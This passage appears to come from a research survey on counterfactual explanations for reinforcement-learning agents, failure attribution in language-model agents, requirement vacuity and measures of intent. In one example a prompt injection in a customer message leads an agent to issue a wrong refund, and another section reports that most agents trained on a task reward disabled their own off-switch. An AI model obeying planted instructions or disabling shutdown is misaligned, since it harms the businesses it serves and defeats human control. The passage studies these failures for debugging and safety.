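The search builds a tree with the current state at the root. In each of 300 rounds, it follows the tree down to a promising or little-explored state, tries every action there and scores the results. It estimates certainty by repeating the sequence ten times in the simulator. Finally, it discards states where the agent does not choose the desired action and returns the remaining state with the best weighted sum of the three properties.

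Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL, which uses a neural network to turn the current state into one where the agent should take the desired action. They ran the comparison in a small grid world, where the agent has to shoot a dragon while trees grow back and block its way, and in a version of Frozen Lake.

| | RACCER, grid world | GANterfactual-RL, grid world | RACCER, Frozen Lake | GANterfactual-RL, Frozen Lake |
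|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returned an answer | 75% | 100% | 81% | 100% |
| Agent takes the desired action there | 100% | 58% | 100% | 46% |
| Possible under the rules | 100% | 76% | 100% | 100% |

The second row shows 100% partly by definition, because RACCER discards all other states. When the simulator repeated the action sequences with new random events, the agent chose the desired action in about 82% of runs in the grid world and 92% in Frozen Lake.

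RACCER returned no answer for 123 questions in the grid world. Of these, 80 concerned an action that a well-trained agent would never take, such as moving left when the dragon is on the far right. For the other 43, about 9% of all questions, an answer existed but the search missed it. In Frozen Lake, the search missed the answers to five of 400 questions. RACCER does not indicate whether an unanswered question has an answer, so someone has to examine each one.

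In a user study, people who had seen RACCER's explanations were somewhat better at predicting what the agent would do. Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, later tested the method on a larger problem, in which an agent moves bicycles between five stations of a hire scheme. A state has 38 features. They also added two versions that replace the tree with an evolutionary search, one of which looks for different actions in the past instead of the future:

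| Version | Seconds per explanation | Share of features that differ |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 191 | 0.31 |
| Evolutionary, future actions | 35 | 0.57 |
| Evolutionary, past actions | 71 | 0.59 |

All three found an answer in 99% of cases, although any change of action counted as a success, which makes the task easier. The faster versions produce larger differences, but even the original's states differ in about 12 of the 38 features. A user would have to work out which of these differences changed the agent's action.

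### What a search cannot prove

None of these methods gives a lower bound on the size of the change. The closest scene that Yaacov and colleagues find gives only an upper bound, and a smaller change may exist. It could involve an obstacle with a low estimate of responsibility, or a position that the search did not sample. The particle swarm in model repair had the same weakness, and the region method that gave a lower bound there needs a model of the system. With only a simulator, one can compare the search with an exhaustive one on small problems, as Elimelech and colleagues did, but the result may not carry over to larger ones.

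In a deterministic simulator, a successful run shows that the change works for that exact scene. The change may still fail if an obstacle is a few centimetres further left. The closest scene without a crash leaves no margin, like a policy that only just meets its limit, so an engineer should also test slightly different scenes.

If the simulator is random, the number of runs matters too. When a sequence leads to the desired action in all ten of RACCER's simulations, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for its true success rate still extends down to 0.69. The search also favours sequences that succeeded by chance. A sequence that works 80% of the time has about an 11% chance of succeeding in all ten simulations, so among hundreds of such candidates, dozens would look perfect. Testing the chosen sequence with new runs removes this bias. Showing with 95% confidence that it fails at most 1% of the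 time requires 299 new runs without a failure.

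## Finding the step at which a language-model agent went wrong

A language-model agent is another system that one can study only by running it. The agent receives a task in words and works through it in steps such as searching documents, running code or issuing refunds. At each step, the language model reads the conversation so far and chooses an action, and the result is added to the conversation. In MDP terms, the state is this conversation together with everything the agent can affect, such as files and databases. The language model is the policy, and it usually randomises, so the same conversation can lead to different actions.

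However, nobody knows the transition probabilities, and one cannot estimate them by counting because almost every conversation is unique. This rules out the counterfactual MDPs that the k-change program relies on. To find where the agent went wrong, one can instead read the log of the run and make a judgement, or restore an earlier state and let the agent continue from there.

### Decisive errors

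Much of this research uses a definition from Who&When, a collection of failed runs published in 2025. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, restate it formally. Suppose someone corrects the action at step i of a failed run and the agents then continue by themselves. If the new run succeeds, step i is a decisive error. A run can contain several, so the benchmark uses the earliest:

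i* = the smallest i for which correcting step i turns failure into success

This is a change to one action, like the k-change program with k = 1, but the agents choose all later actions afresh instead of repeating the observed ones. The lack of a model also leaves two gaps in the definition:

- The k-change program compares all alternative actions. Here an action can be any text, and a message with the complete solution would rescue almost any run at the first step. One therefore has to decide beforehand which steps contain errors and what correcting them means.
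- The formula treats the result of a correction as certain, although the agents might then succeed in only six runs out of ten.

Who&When contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents that answer research questions. A hand-built team called Magentic-One produced 58 of them, and teams that a program assembled produced the other 126. Each label gives the responsible agent, the decisive step and a reason. Experts agreed on the labels over several rounds, but they did not rerun the agents to check their judgements of what a correction would have achieved. People reading the same run can also be looking for different steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) looks for the origin of a failure, the first point where the run went off course in a way that later caused the failure, and allows this point to come before the labelled step.

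### Judging from the log

The simplest method is to give a language model the whole log and ask it for the decisive step. Liao and colleagues' method instead traces the information behind the final answer back through the log, marks where errors entered and where agents got stuck in loops, and selects up to four candidate steps. In what they call "counterfactual verification", a model then judges, by reasoning alone, whether correcting each candidate would have prevented the failure.

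The table shows how often such methods found the labelled step. The 2025 figures are the original results as reported in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026). The figures for directly prompted models come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

| Method | Hand-built team | Assembled teams |
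|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 4.2% | 19.1% |
| Original results, 2025 | 8.8% | 25.5% |
| Liao and colleagues, with GPT-4o | 32.8% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, asked directly | 39.3% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly | 35.7% | 52.4% |

The highest result for both groups together appears to be 50.0%, from *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which filters out irrelevant steps before an existing method judges the rest. The ranking at the top is uncertain because the percentages of Zheng and colleagues match a test on only 28 and 63 logs. Their 39.3% would then be 11 logs out of 28, and the true rate could lie between about 20% and 60%. They also write that the large commercial models do only modestly better than small ones on the hand-built team, but they report 25% to 39% for the large models and at most 11% for the small ones.

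Newer benchmarks are larger because their makers insert the errors themselves. *Who&When Pro* replays the beginning of a successful run exactly and then injects a single error, which gives 12,326 failures with a known faulty step. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds the faulty step in 90.9% of the 6,257 failures that have text logs, without using a language model. Its program counts words and short strings of characters in each step and learns from labelled logs which of them distinguish the faulty step from the others.

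The same program does much worse on natural failures. After training on labelled runs from each benchmark, it finds 27.1% of the steps where the agent went wrong in TraceElephant and 37.5% in CatchBench, whose runs come from Who&When. These were the best results in the comparison, although the language models tested were fairly small and old.

Injected errors apparently leave traces in the wording, since the program still finds 86.8% of them when the content words are hidden. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that for one agent, ALFAgent, the injection leaves no reasoning after the faulty step. Picking the last step with any reasoning therefore finds the error 99.7% of the time.

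Labels for natural failures can be predictable too. In Naagarajan and Streif's data, a rule that always picks the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time. Most of their customer-service agents fail by giving up and passing the customer to a human, and by convention the label then marks that point. Only 66 of 596 failures contain an action that demonstrably made the goal unreachable. In Duan and colleagues' tests, however, the last step was right for only about 2% of runs in TraceElephant and 1% in CatchBench.

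Zheng and colleagues studied the internal activations of seven small models as the models read the Who&When logs. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from these activations which step was labelled as the failure. In the logs of assembled teams, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters identified 14.3% of the labelled steps with the best prompt, while the probe identified 47.6%. They conclude that the models contain more information about the failing step than their answers do.

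To test whether a model can use this information, they identified attention heads that focus on the labelled step and others that determine the answer. They then pushed the answer towards the step the first group focused on. This "grafting" raised the model's accuracy to 30.2%.

The probe result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the probes were trained on labelled logs while the prompted models were given no examples. A probe may therefore have learned regularities in the labels. Duan and colleagues reach 37.5% on what appear to be the same logs using word counts and no language model. Grafting is better evidence because it changes the model's own answer, but it also uses labelled logs to choose the attention heads.

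### Deciding a step again

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, executes the alternative instead of reasoning about it. The method treats a run as a structural causal model. At step k, the agent sees the text sₖ and draws an action aₖ from its policy π(· | sₖ), and a tool returns the result oₖ. At the end, a function supplied by the user scores the outcome. One can intervene on a step in five ways:

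- draw the action again from the same policy;
- force a particular action;
- replace the tool's result;
- edit the conversation;
- switch to another model from that step on.

To locate a failure, the method uses the first of these. It keeps all actions before step k, samples aₖ again and lets the agent continue to the end. Many repetitions give an estimate of how often the run still fails. The effect of step k is the difference between this estimate and the outcome of the observed run, which failed. Unlike a counterfactual MDP, the method does not hold the random draws of the observed run fixed, so it estimates how often the agent would fail from that point, not what would have happened on that occasion.

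In Shah's example, a customer's message contains a planted instruction to issue a full refund, and the agent obeys. Suppose it does so in 30% of runs:

| Step decided again | Probability of the wrong refund | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Decides to refund | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Issues the refund | 1 | 0 |
| Writes a confirmation | 1 | 0 |

Looking up the order was harmless. It has a large effect only because going back to that step gives the agent another chance to decide about the refund. Shah therefore locates the failure at the "point of commitment", the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. This correctly identifies the decision rather than the tool call that carried it out.

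The answer can depend on the number of reruns, though. Suppose the agent notices its mistake 5% of the time just before it issues the refund. The interval for that step would probably include zero with 20 reruns but exclude it with several hundred, which would move the point of commitment to the tool call.

When a failure requires two errors, adding up the effects of the individual steps counts part of the effect twice. Suppose a run fails only if both step 1 and step 2 go wrong, and each goes wrong with probability 0.3 when the agent decides again. Starting again from step 1, which redoes both steps, lowers the probability of failure from 1 to 0.09, an effect of 0.91. Starting again from step 2 lowers it from 1 to 0.3, an effect of 0.7. The two effects add up to 1.61, but the total reduction cannot exceed 0.91.

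Shah divides the total with Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a joint result. Let v(S) be the probability of failure when the steps in S keep their observed actions and the agent decides all others again. Here v is 0.09 with no step kept, 0.3 with either one and 1 with both. The Shapley value of a step is the average increase in v when one adds it to the kept steps, over all orders of adding them:

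½ · (0.3 − 0.09) + ½ · (1 − 0.3) = 0.455

Each step receives half of the 0.91. In a test on an artificial model with this structure and a third, irrelevant step, the method estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about 0 for the irrelevant one. In another artificial model, it found the planted decisive step. These tests show that the estimators work when their assumptions hold. Shah also demonstrates the method on a support agent with simulated tools, but does not test it on real failures with a known cause.

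### Replacing a step

Drawing an action again can only reveal mistakes that the agent might have avoided. An agent that never reads the refund policy will skip it in every rerun. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, therefore have another model propose a replacement action. They restore the state before the chosen step, carry out the replacement and let the same agent continue five times. They also run a placebo, in which the agent's original action takes the place of the replacement. The score is

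success rate after the replacement − success rate after the original action.

The placebo matters because agents often recover by themselves. When restarted from a random step with the original action, they succeeded in 27.7% of cases, which a method without a placebo would count as successful repairs.

The test used 62 failures in the simulated back office of an online shop. Grok 4.7 scored highest of the 13 models, with 51.3 points (confidence interval 40 to 63), but no two models differed by a statistically significant amount. The ranking changes if models are scored by how often they choose the step that other models preferred. GPT-6 Astra came first on that measure but eighth at repairing the runs.

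In one failed run of 44 steps, the agent paid a customer's refunds but left something out of the email at step 43. Nine of the 13 models proposed a better email. With it, the agent succeeded in four or five of five continuations, compared with one for the placebo. Two other models had the agent look up an order at step 34, and it then succeeded in three of five continuations, compared with none for the placebo. Both changes are valid one-action repairs, though only one of the steps would match a label. Another model changed a correct refund at step 42, and the agent then failed in every continuation.

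### Where the chance of success falls

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, used reruns to check judgements made from logs. They restarted a programming agent from many points in 47 failed runs and estimated its probability of success at each. They call the step where this probability fell most the decisive step. Four leading language models read the same logs to find the first mistake in each. Of their 188 answers, 26 said there was no mistake and only 7 gave the decisive step. For 66% of the labels, the measured probability of success did not fall at the labelled step. A human annotator did only somewhat better, with no drop at five of ten tested labels.

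The exact percentages are uncertain because the estimates at the labels used as few as 16 reruns each. With 16 reruns, a real drop of ten percentage points would show up as no drop about a third of the time. The decisive steps were often uncertain too. Still, the labels were of little use for deciding when to start over. Restarting the task at the best measured point raised the expected success rate from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting at a judge's label lowered it by 0.03 to 0.08.

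A label with no drop may still mark a real error, because the drop compares an action with what the agent usually does. Suppose an agent should read the refund policy at step 5 and issues an irreversible refund at step 40. It always pays the right amount if it has read the policy, but only one time in ten if it hasn't. In the observed run, it skipped the policy and paid the wrong amount.

| Definition of the step | Agent skips the policy in 80% of runs | Agent always skips it |
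|---|---|---|
| Earliest whose correction leads to success (Who&When) | 5 | 5 |
| Latest where deciding again helps (Shah) | 40 | 40 |
| Largest drop in the chance of success (Shen and colleagues) | 5 | 40 |
| First that puts the goal out of reach (Naagarajan and Streif) | 40 | 40 |

An agent that skips the policy in 80% of runs starts with a success probability of 0.28. It loses 0.18 at step 5 and the remaining 0.10 at step 40. If it always skips the policy, it starts at 0.10 and loses nothing at step 5, even though a developer should make it read the policy. Shen and colleagues' results therefore show that the labels rarely mark where this agent lost its chance of success. Nobody replaced the labelled actions with better ones, so the results do not show that correcting those steps would have failed.

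### The case for requiring reruns

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, want reruns to become a standard of evidence for claims that an agent failed because of something in its history. Someone making such a claim should restore a state from the middle of the run, change only that part of the history, and let the same agent continue. Depending on the claim, the change can be to repair earlier errors, attribute the same text to a different source, substitute neutral text of the same length, or insert an error. They would also accept an estimation method validated on such tests.

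They also ask for a replay certificate, a measurement of how well the restored state reproduces the original. Several existing methods run interventions, and of these they consider Shah's the closest to their standard, but no method they reviewed reports such a measurement.

In a collection of attacks on agents, 84.9% of the successful attacks arrived through responses from online services. This figure mostly reflects how the collection was built, because 84.6% of the classified tasks used this route. It is therefore weak evidence that agents trust such responses too much.

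The other warning is that comparing restored copies of a state only with each other can miss errors in the restoration. They saved 24 states of a test environment with randomly failing tools and restored each one five times. The five copies always agreed with each other, but the copies differed from the original continuation in 9 of the 24 states when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 when 20% failed. The saved states did not include the position in the sequence of random numbers, and adding it removed every difference.

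But the differences never changed the final result, and a fixed script chose the actions instead of a language model. The experiment shows how restoring a state can go wrong, but not that such errors have distorted any published attribution. The failed labels in Shen and colleagues' study are stronger evidence for requiring reruns. Shen and colleagues also checked files and outputs after every replayed step, and could reproduce only 70 of 94 runs. Canale and Soulis likewise check that every tool result is identical before they intervene.

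Restoring the environment perfectly does not guarantee that the language model will produce the same output again. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same random seed to a commercially hosted model, and the outputs differed in all four comparisons. A model on their own servers reproduced its output in all 34 calls. With a hosted model, one can usually compare only success rates over many runs.

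### Side effects, several errors and cost

Rerunning an agent with real tools would repeat actions such as sending an email or paying a refund. Shah excludes tools that take such actions, and Canale and Soulis work in a simulation. Editing a mistake out of the agent's history also doesn't undo its effects. If the agent deleted the wrong file, the file is still missing when the agent continues. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that a history without the mistake and an environment with its effects would not occur together naturally. To measure the full effect of the error, one has to restore the file as well.

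An irreversible action has to be stopped before it happens, and this appears to require a different skill from explaining it later. Canale and Soulis let models watch the same 62 failing runs and replace one action before it took effect, without knowing how the run would end. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 30.6 points at this and 45.2 at diagnosing the finished runs. The other three models tested in both roles showed no clear difference.

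An agent can make several errors that are each enough to cause failure, as with the application that lacked both a payslip and a signature. If it makes two such errors and would repeat both, correcting only one doesn't prevent the failure, so the run has no decisive error by the Who&When definition. Shapley values based on redrawn actions are also zero then, because the agent fails whichever steps it decides again. Only replacing both actions would reveal the problem. For 5 of the 62 failures in the back-office test, none of the 13 models could repair the run with one action, and Canale and Soulis suspect that some failures combine independent mistakes. In other runs the loss is gradual, and about two thirds of the judges' labels in Shen and colleagues' study belong to runs where no single step accounts for half of the loss.

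Reruns also take a lot of computation. Shen and colleagues needed an average of 331 continuations per failed run, while Duan and colleagues' program analyses a log in about nine milliseconds. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a test that takes less computation because it changes what the agent sees at one step and resamples only that decision. This shows whether the agent would have acted differently at that step, but not whether the run would have succeeded.

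One could also use a log-based method to pick a few candidate steps and rerun only those. On CatchBench, the top three candidates from Duan and colleagues' program include the labelled step for 78% of failures. But the program learned from labels made without reruns, so its candidates may not include the step where a change would have helped most.

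## Use in verification, accountability and human understanding

An engineer who knows which change would have prevented a failure still has to correct the system. Other people may also need the explanation, for example to decide who is responsible for an accident or to work with the system every day.

### Check, explain, correct, check again

With a model of the system, an engineer can work through these steps:

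1. Check the requirement with a model checker.
2. If the system violates it, obtain a counterexample.
3. Compute the smallest change that would meet the requirement.
4. Decide whether the fault lies in the policy, the model or the requirement.
5. Correct it.
6. Check all the requirements again, including those the system already met.

For the impatient client and the limit of 0.2, the third step gives several answers, such as quitting at Rework with probability 0.145 or asking for rework on 20.8% of applications.

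Software cannot do the fourth step, because each method changes only what the user allows it to change. A search over policies will return a new policy even if the real problem is a badly estimated probability. Some evidence helps with the decision, such as whether any policy can meet the limit and whether the repaired probability lies within the confidence interval of the original estimate.

The requirement can be wrong too. The state Rejected includes clients who walk away, and the bank itself turns down only 2.85% of impatient clients. If whoever set the limit meant it to cover only the bank's decisions, the requirement needs correcting and the procedure may be fine.

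The final check is necessary because a change that removes one failure can create another. Suppose the bank has few reviewers and also requires that at most 25% of these clients resubmit an application. Currently, 14% do. If clients quit at Rework with probability 0.145, rejections fall to the limit, but 41% of clients resubmit, violating the second requirement.

No change at Rework alone can meet both limits. The limit on rejections allows clients to quit there with probability at most 0.145, while the limit on resubmissions requires at least 0.47. A client who consults an adviser before applying meets both limits, even without becoming less likely to quit at Rework. This client is rejected with probability 0.076 and resubmits with probability 0.03. The smallest change that meets both limits therefore alters two decisions, neither at Rework.

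An engineer who knows all the requirements can put them into the optimisation problem from the start. The final check is still useful for requirements that nobody thought relevant, and for cases where the correction made in practice differs from the computed change. For example, a bank that aims to ask for rework on 20.8% of applications may only get down to 25%.

### Meeting a requirement for the wrong reason

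A system can pass the final check without doing what the author of the requirement intended. For example, clients may be required to resubmit later if the bank asks them for rework. A client who always consults an adviser and then quits meets this requirement with probability 1 because the bank never asks that client for rework, a case logicians call vacuous satisfaction.

In *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, Bacchiani (2026) applies a counterfactual test to learned policies, asking whether a run would still satisfy the formula if the required event were impossible. One example is a version of Frozen Lake with an added rule that an agent that enters an activation square must later visit a reset square. Two eight-move routes reach the goal safely and obey this rule, one by passing through both squares and the other by avoiding the activation square.

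To apply the test, one replaces "reset" in the formula with "false". The additional rule then becomes "never enter the activation square". The route that avoids this square still satisfies the formula, so the reset requirement played no part in its success. The other route no longer satisfies it. For a whole policy, the vacuity score is

V = 1 − Pr(the run needs the event | the run satisfies the formula).

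A policy can have a high score even if it would meet the requirement. A client who consults first, then applies and always resubmits has a score of 0.9 because the bank asks for rework in only one case in ten. Among clients who are certain to meet the requirement, the lowest possible score is 0.52, for one who applies straight away, but that client is rejected almost five times as often.

Bacchiani therefore compares each score with the lowest score that any sufficiently successful policy can achieve, and with the average score of learned policies that have about the same reward and probability of satisfaction. The two clients would not count as comparable, because one gets the loan noticeably more often.

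The experiments used three kinds of reward. The first was the task's own reward, the second paid only for satisfying the formula at the end, and the third also rewarded progress towards satisfying it. Bacchiani distinguishes six situations that a report of success rates alone would not separate:

| Situation | Example | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good policies use the requirement differently | Frozen Lake: the score depended on the reward used in training | Test the policy in situations that trigger the requirement |
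| The environment settles the matter | Taxi: every policy avoided the state that makes a maintenance visit necessary | Do not credit the training |
| Policies differ, but not because of the reward | Office deliveries: each permitted order went unused in about half the runs | Do not attribute the difference to the reward |
| The task reward conflicts with the requirement | With the task reward alone, 47 of 50 agents disabled their own off-switch | Reconcile the two goals |
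| Some rewards fail to teach the requirement | Coloured grid: 28 of 28 agents succeeded when rewarded for progress, and none with the other rewards | Change the training |
| The test of the requirement's influence is invalid | Many changes to published specifications failed basic checks | Design another test |

On Frozen Lake, with 50 training runs per reward, rewarding only final success produced scores 0.24 higher on average than those of comparable policies, while rewarding progress produced scores 0.17 lower. The two rewards have the same optimal policies, so they influenced only which of several equally good policies the agent learned. A score of 0 was possible on this map, so the map did not force the result. This is good evidence that policies can differ in ways their success rates don't show, but it comes from a single small grid.

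For such cases, Bacchiani also advises preferring the policy that exercises the requirement. That seems right only if the triggering situation is harmless or unavoidable. If a robot must clean up whatever it spills, one that never spills is preferable to one that spills and then cleans up. Tests that force a spill would show whether the first robot can clean up too.

Bacchiani proves that weakening a requirement, training again and comparing the policies can fail to show whether the requirement influenced training. A policy that satisfies the full formula with certainty also satisfies the weaker one with certainty, so it is optimal for both. If such a policy exists, any difference between the two training runs may be accidental. Of the 4,526 places to try such a change across 173 published specifications, only 631 passed the basic checks.

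A better comparison is between agents trained to visit the activation square and agents trained to avoid it. Their behaviour differed clearly, so the specification can influence training, but the weakening test measures that influence poorly.

### Evidence of intention after an accident

After an accident, investigators may want to know whether a system was working towards the harmful result or could hardly have prevented it. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, compare the system's policy with everything it could have done. For each state, a model checker computes three probabilities of reaching the harmful event: the lowest that any policy achieves (Pmin), the highest (Pmax), and the probability under the actual policy (P). They define

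- agency = Pmax − Pmin
- intention quotient = (P − Pmin) / (Pmax − Pmin)

Agency measures how much the system could influence the result. The quotient is 0 if the system did all it could to avoid the event and 1 if it did all it could to cause it. The comparison can exclude unreasonable policies, such as never moving the car.

For an impatient client who applies, is asked for rework and quits, the numbers are:

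| State | Pmin | Client | Pmax | Agency | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.02 | 0.411 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Application | 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Rework | 0.2 | 0.76 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The agency of a whole run is the average agency over its states. The run's quotient is an average over the same states weighted by agency, so states where the choice matters count for more. This client's quotient is 0.56, and the average agency is 0.55, including the final state, where agency is 0.

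In their case study, Cano Córdoba and colleagues draw a conclusion only when agency is at least 0.5. They count a quotient of 0.75 or more as evidence of intention, and one of 0.25 or less as evidence against it. By these thresholds, the evidence from the impatient client's behaviour is inconclusive.

In the case study, a car hits a pedestrian at a crosswalk. A parked truck blocks the car's view and the road is slippery. The model has about 120,000 states, and at each step the car can brake, accelerate or coast. On the observed run the quotient was 0.73, but agency was only 0.18, because by then the car could do little to change the result.

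When the evidence is insufficient, the method examines similar scenarios. Here it varied the slippery stretch of road, the pedestrian's caution and the presence of the truck. It added five scenarios at a time until the averages allowed a verdict or the total reached 100. The researchers compared three driving policies:

| | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios examined | 21 | 100 | 26 |
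| Intention quotient | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Agency | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Verdict | Evidence of intention | Inconclusive | Evidence against intention |

The three cars were hard to tell apart on the observed run alone. The additional scenarios distinguished them, but these scenarios are not minimal changes. The method samples them from ranges an expert chooses, and including more scenarios with a dry road or a clear view would probably raise the average agency. The verdict on Car 1 therefore depends mainly on what it would have done on other occasions, which is similar to using character evidence in a trial. Stopping as soon as the averages cross the thresholds also makes it easier to reach a verdict by chance.

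A car can have a high quotient whether it aims to hit pedestrians or ignores them. If driving fast brings the probability of a collision close to its maximum, a car whose only goal is to arrive early will also score high. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, claims only "evidence" of intention, because the method does not model the system's beliefs.

A system that intends the event may also have a quotient below 1, perhaps because its training stopped too early, it has other goals, or it learned from an inaccurate model of the world. The thesis adds a measure of commitment. A system is committed to an event if, after some point in the run, its quotient stays above a threshold whenever the event is neither almost impossible nor almost certain. This would distinguish sustained pursuit of a collision from a single bad decision.

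### Do the explanations help people?

The most detailed user study tested RACCER, which searches for nearby states where an agent would act differently. Gajcin and Dusparic recruited 153 people online and kept the 121 who passed attention checks. Of these, 63 saw RACCER's explanations and 58 saw those of GANterfactual-RL, which generates alternative states with a neural network.

The participants studied two agents in the grid world with the dragon. One agent avoided the high cost of breaking down walls, and the other tried to finish quickly. For each agent, participants saw ten situations, each with two alternative states in which the agent would have chopped or shot instead. They then predicted the agent's action in ten new situations without explanations. Finally, they chose the better agent for someone who wants to save costs and for someone in a hurry.

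| | RACCER | GANterfactual-RL | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 76.2% | 70.9% | 0.019 |
| Correct choice of agent | 53.2% | 58.6% | 0.65 |

The improvement in prediction is about one more correct answer in 20. Participants also rated RACCER's explanations as more useful, detailed and complete, but not as more trustworthy, reliable or actionable. The study had no group without explanations, so it shows that one kind of counterfactual worked better than the other, but not how much either helped. It may understate RACCER's advantage, because the researchers removed impossible states, which only the other method produces.

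Neither group did much better than chance at choosing between the agents. Gajcin (2025), in *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, suggests that explanations of single decisions are poor at revealing general preferences, and notes that an earlier study of GANterfactual-RL had a similar result. This is a problem for anyone using such explanations to decide which system to deploy.

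The same thesis tests "even if" explanations, also called semifactuals. They describe a very different situation in which the agent would still have made the same decision, for example "even if the tree had not been there, the agent would not have shot". Gajcin divided 90 people into three groups. Two saw explanations from new methods that search the agent's possible past or future, and the third saw explanations from a method adapted from classifiers. After nine examples, they predicted the agent's actions in new situations:

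| Explanations | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| New method, future | 77.6% |
| New method, past | 75.0% |
| Adapted from classifiers | 68.6% |

Neither these differences nor those in the ratings were statistically significant. But the nine-percentage-point gap between the first and last rows is larger than the gap in the RACCER study, and the groups were smaller. The study was probably too small to show whether the new explanations are better, so its results are little evidence that they are not.

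In a study closer to debugging, Olson and colleagues (2019) found, according to Gajcin, that counterfactuals could help people recognise game-playing agents that relied on artificially inserted pixels instead of the game itself. Such an agent may perform well until the pixels disappear, so its score alone would not reveal the fault.

Engineers also need explanations for agents that do not yet work well, and RACCER's results for such agents are inconsistent. On Frozen Lake, Gajcin and Dusparic used it to answer 81% of questions about a fully trained agent, but only 44% for one with a tenth of the training. In the thesis, the figures are 80% and 88%.

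### From small games to bicycles

The 2026 software for self-adaptive systems applies these methods to the bicycle hire scheme. Gajcin and colleagues found that RACCER's three versions produced only states that were possible, while 18% of the neural network's states were impossible, for example because a station held more bicycles than it has room for. The network takes under a millisecond to produce a result, after about 16 hours of training. The researchers did not measure whether the explanations help users.

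Gajcin's thesis suggests caution about the bicycle results. It searched for states in which the agent would take a particular action, chosen from the agent's four most frequent ones. Every state it found was five actions away, the limit of the search. When the simulator repeated the action sequences with new random events, the estimated probability that the agent would choose the desired action was 0. The 2026 evaluation accepted any change of action and did not report this probability, so its 99% success rate does not show that the method can now reliably reach states where the agent chooses a desired action.

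For most other methods, the tests described earlier measured only computing time, the size of the change and whether the change works. These methods include counterfactual strategies, robust interventions, model repair, planning excuses and the searches for causes and necessary explanations. Finkelstein and colleagues tested their model transforms with simulated observers, and one psychologist gave an opinion on the therapy explanations for one patient. The vacuity and intention measures also have not been tested with the safety reviewers and accident investigators who would use them.

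Even the positive result for RACCER concerns predicting an agent's next action, whereas an engineer has to correct a failure. The ACTER study used a task closer to the engineer's, in which people corrected new crashes. Those who had seen complete alternative sequences did no better than those who had seen only which action should have been different.
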